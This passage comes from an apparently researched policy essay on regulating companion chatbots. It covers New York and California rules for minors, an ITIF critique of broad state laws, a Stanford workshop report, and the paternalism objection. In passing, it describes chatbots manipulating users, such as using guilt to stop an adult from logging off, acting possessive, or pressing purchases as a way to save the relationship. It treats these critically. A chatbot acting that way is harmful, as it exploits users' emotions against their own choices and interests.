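Some terms in New York's law are very broad, which makes it hard for companies to know how to comply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that the law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a 15-year-old asks which of two poems is better, the chatbot's answer could count as a personal opinion, which the law bans even when the user asks for one. A chatbot may also break the law if it shows consideration by remembering that a student's grandmother died three days earlier. Because penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, a cautious company might make its chatbot cold to all teenagers or block them from using it.

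California's wording is narrower in places. It forbids praise that is "disproportionate to the context", so a chatbot could still tell a child that an essay is good. New York's attorney general can issue regulations, and could use them to specify which kinds of reply are allowed. Published tests would also help, if people agree on the answers. Chen's raters agreed well only at the extremes, so a law enforced only against clear cases would be fairer and easier to apply.

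Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, objects to broad rules in general. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills and warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The ban on presenting purchases as a way to save a relationship is one such targeted safeguard. Transparency alone would do less, for the same reason that notices do less.

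### Comfort and paternalism

Strict limits could take comfort away from people who have little of it elsewhere. *AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026), a report written after a workshop that Stanford organised with Anthropic, lists reduced loneliness and low-stakes practice of social skills among the possible benefits. It also describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category". If so, rules that apply only to companion apps would not cover people who befriend a general assistant, while rules for every chatbot would also affect people who only want help with a spreadsheet.

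The month-long trial gives some reason to think the loss would be small for most people. Its warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, so a chatbot that claimed fewer feelings might be about as good for users as one that claimed many. But an average across paid participants is weak evidence about a housebound widower who talks to nobody else, and GPT-4o's users showed how painful a sudden change can be. A company that has to tone down a companion could at least warn users and let them save their conversations.

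The paternalism objection is that adults are entitled to choose their own relationships, including ones other people find foolish. Participants in the Stanford workshop disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should be allowed to foster and where protecting adults becomes paternalism. CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), from a group of trade associations, argued that a children's safety bill should not create new duties towards adults. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls the reaction when the FTC proposed limits on advertising sugary food to children in 1978. The Washington Post accused the agency of trying to become a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers.

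This objection is strong against a ban on intimacy. Someone who chooses a flirtatious companion, knows what it is and can afford it is not obviously making a mistake, and a regulator does not know better what that person needs. The objection is weaker against a ban on manipulation, because manipulation interferes with the choice the objection is meant to protect. If an adult has decided to log off, a chatbot that uses guilt to change that decision does not respect their autonomy.

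Some adults want a possessive character, as they might want a frightening film. Jealousy and pleading could be off by default, with a setting that lets adults turn them on. The user would choose the drama in advance, at a calm moment, and could turn it off without discussing it with the character. An adult who enjoys an invented quarrel has not necessarily agreed to pay to end it, so the ban on using the relationship to sell could apply whatever the setting.
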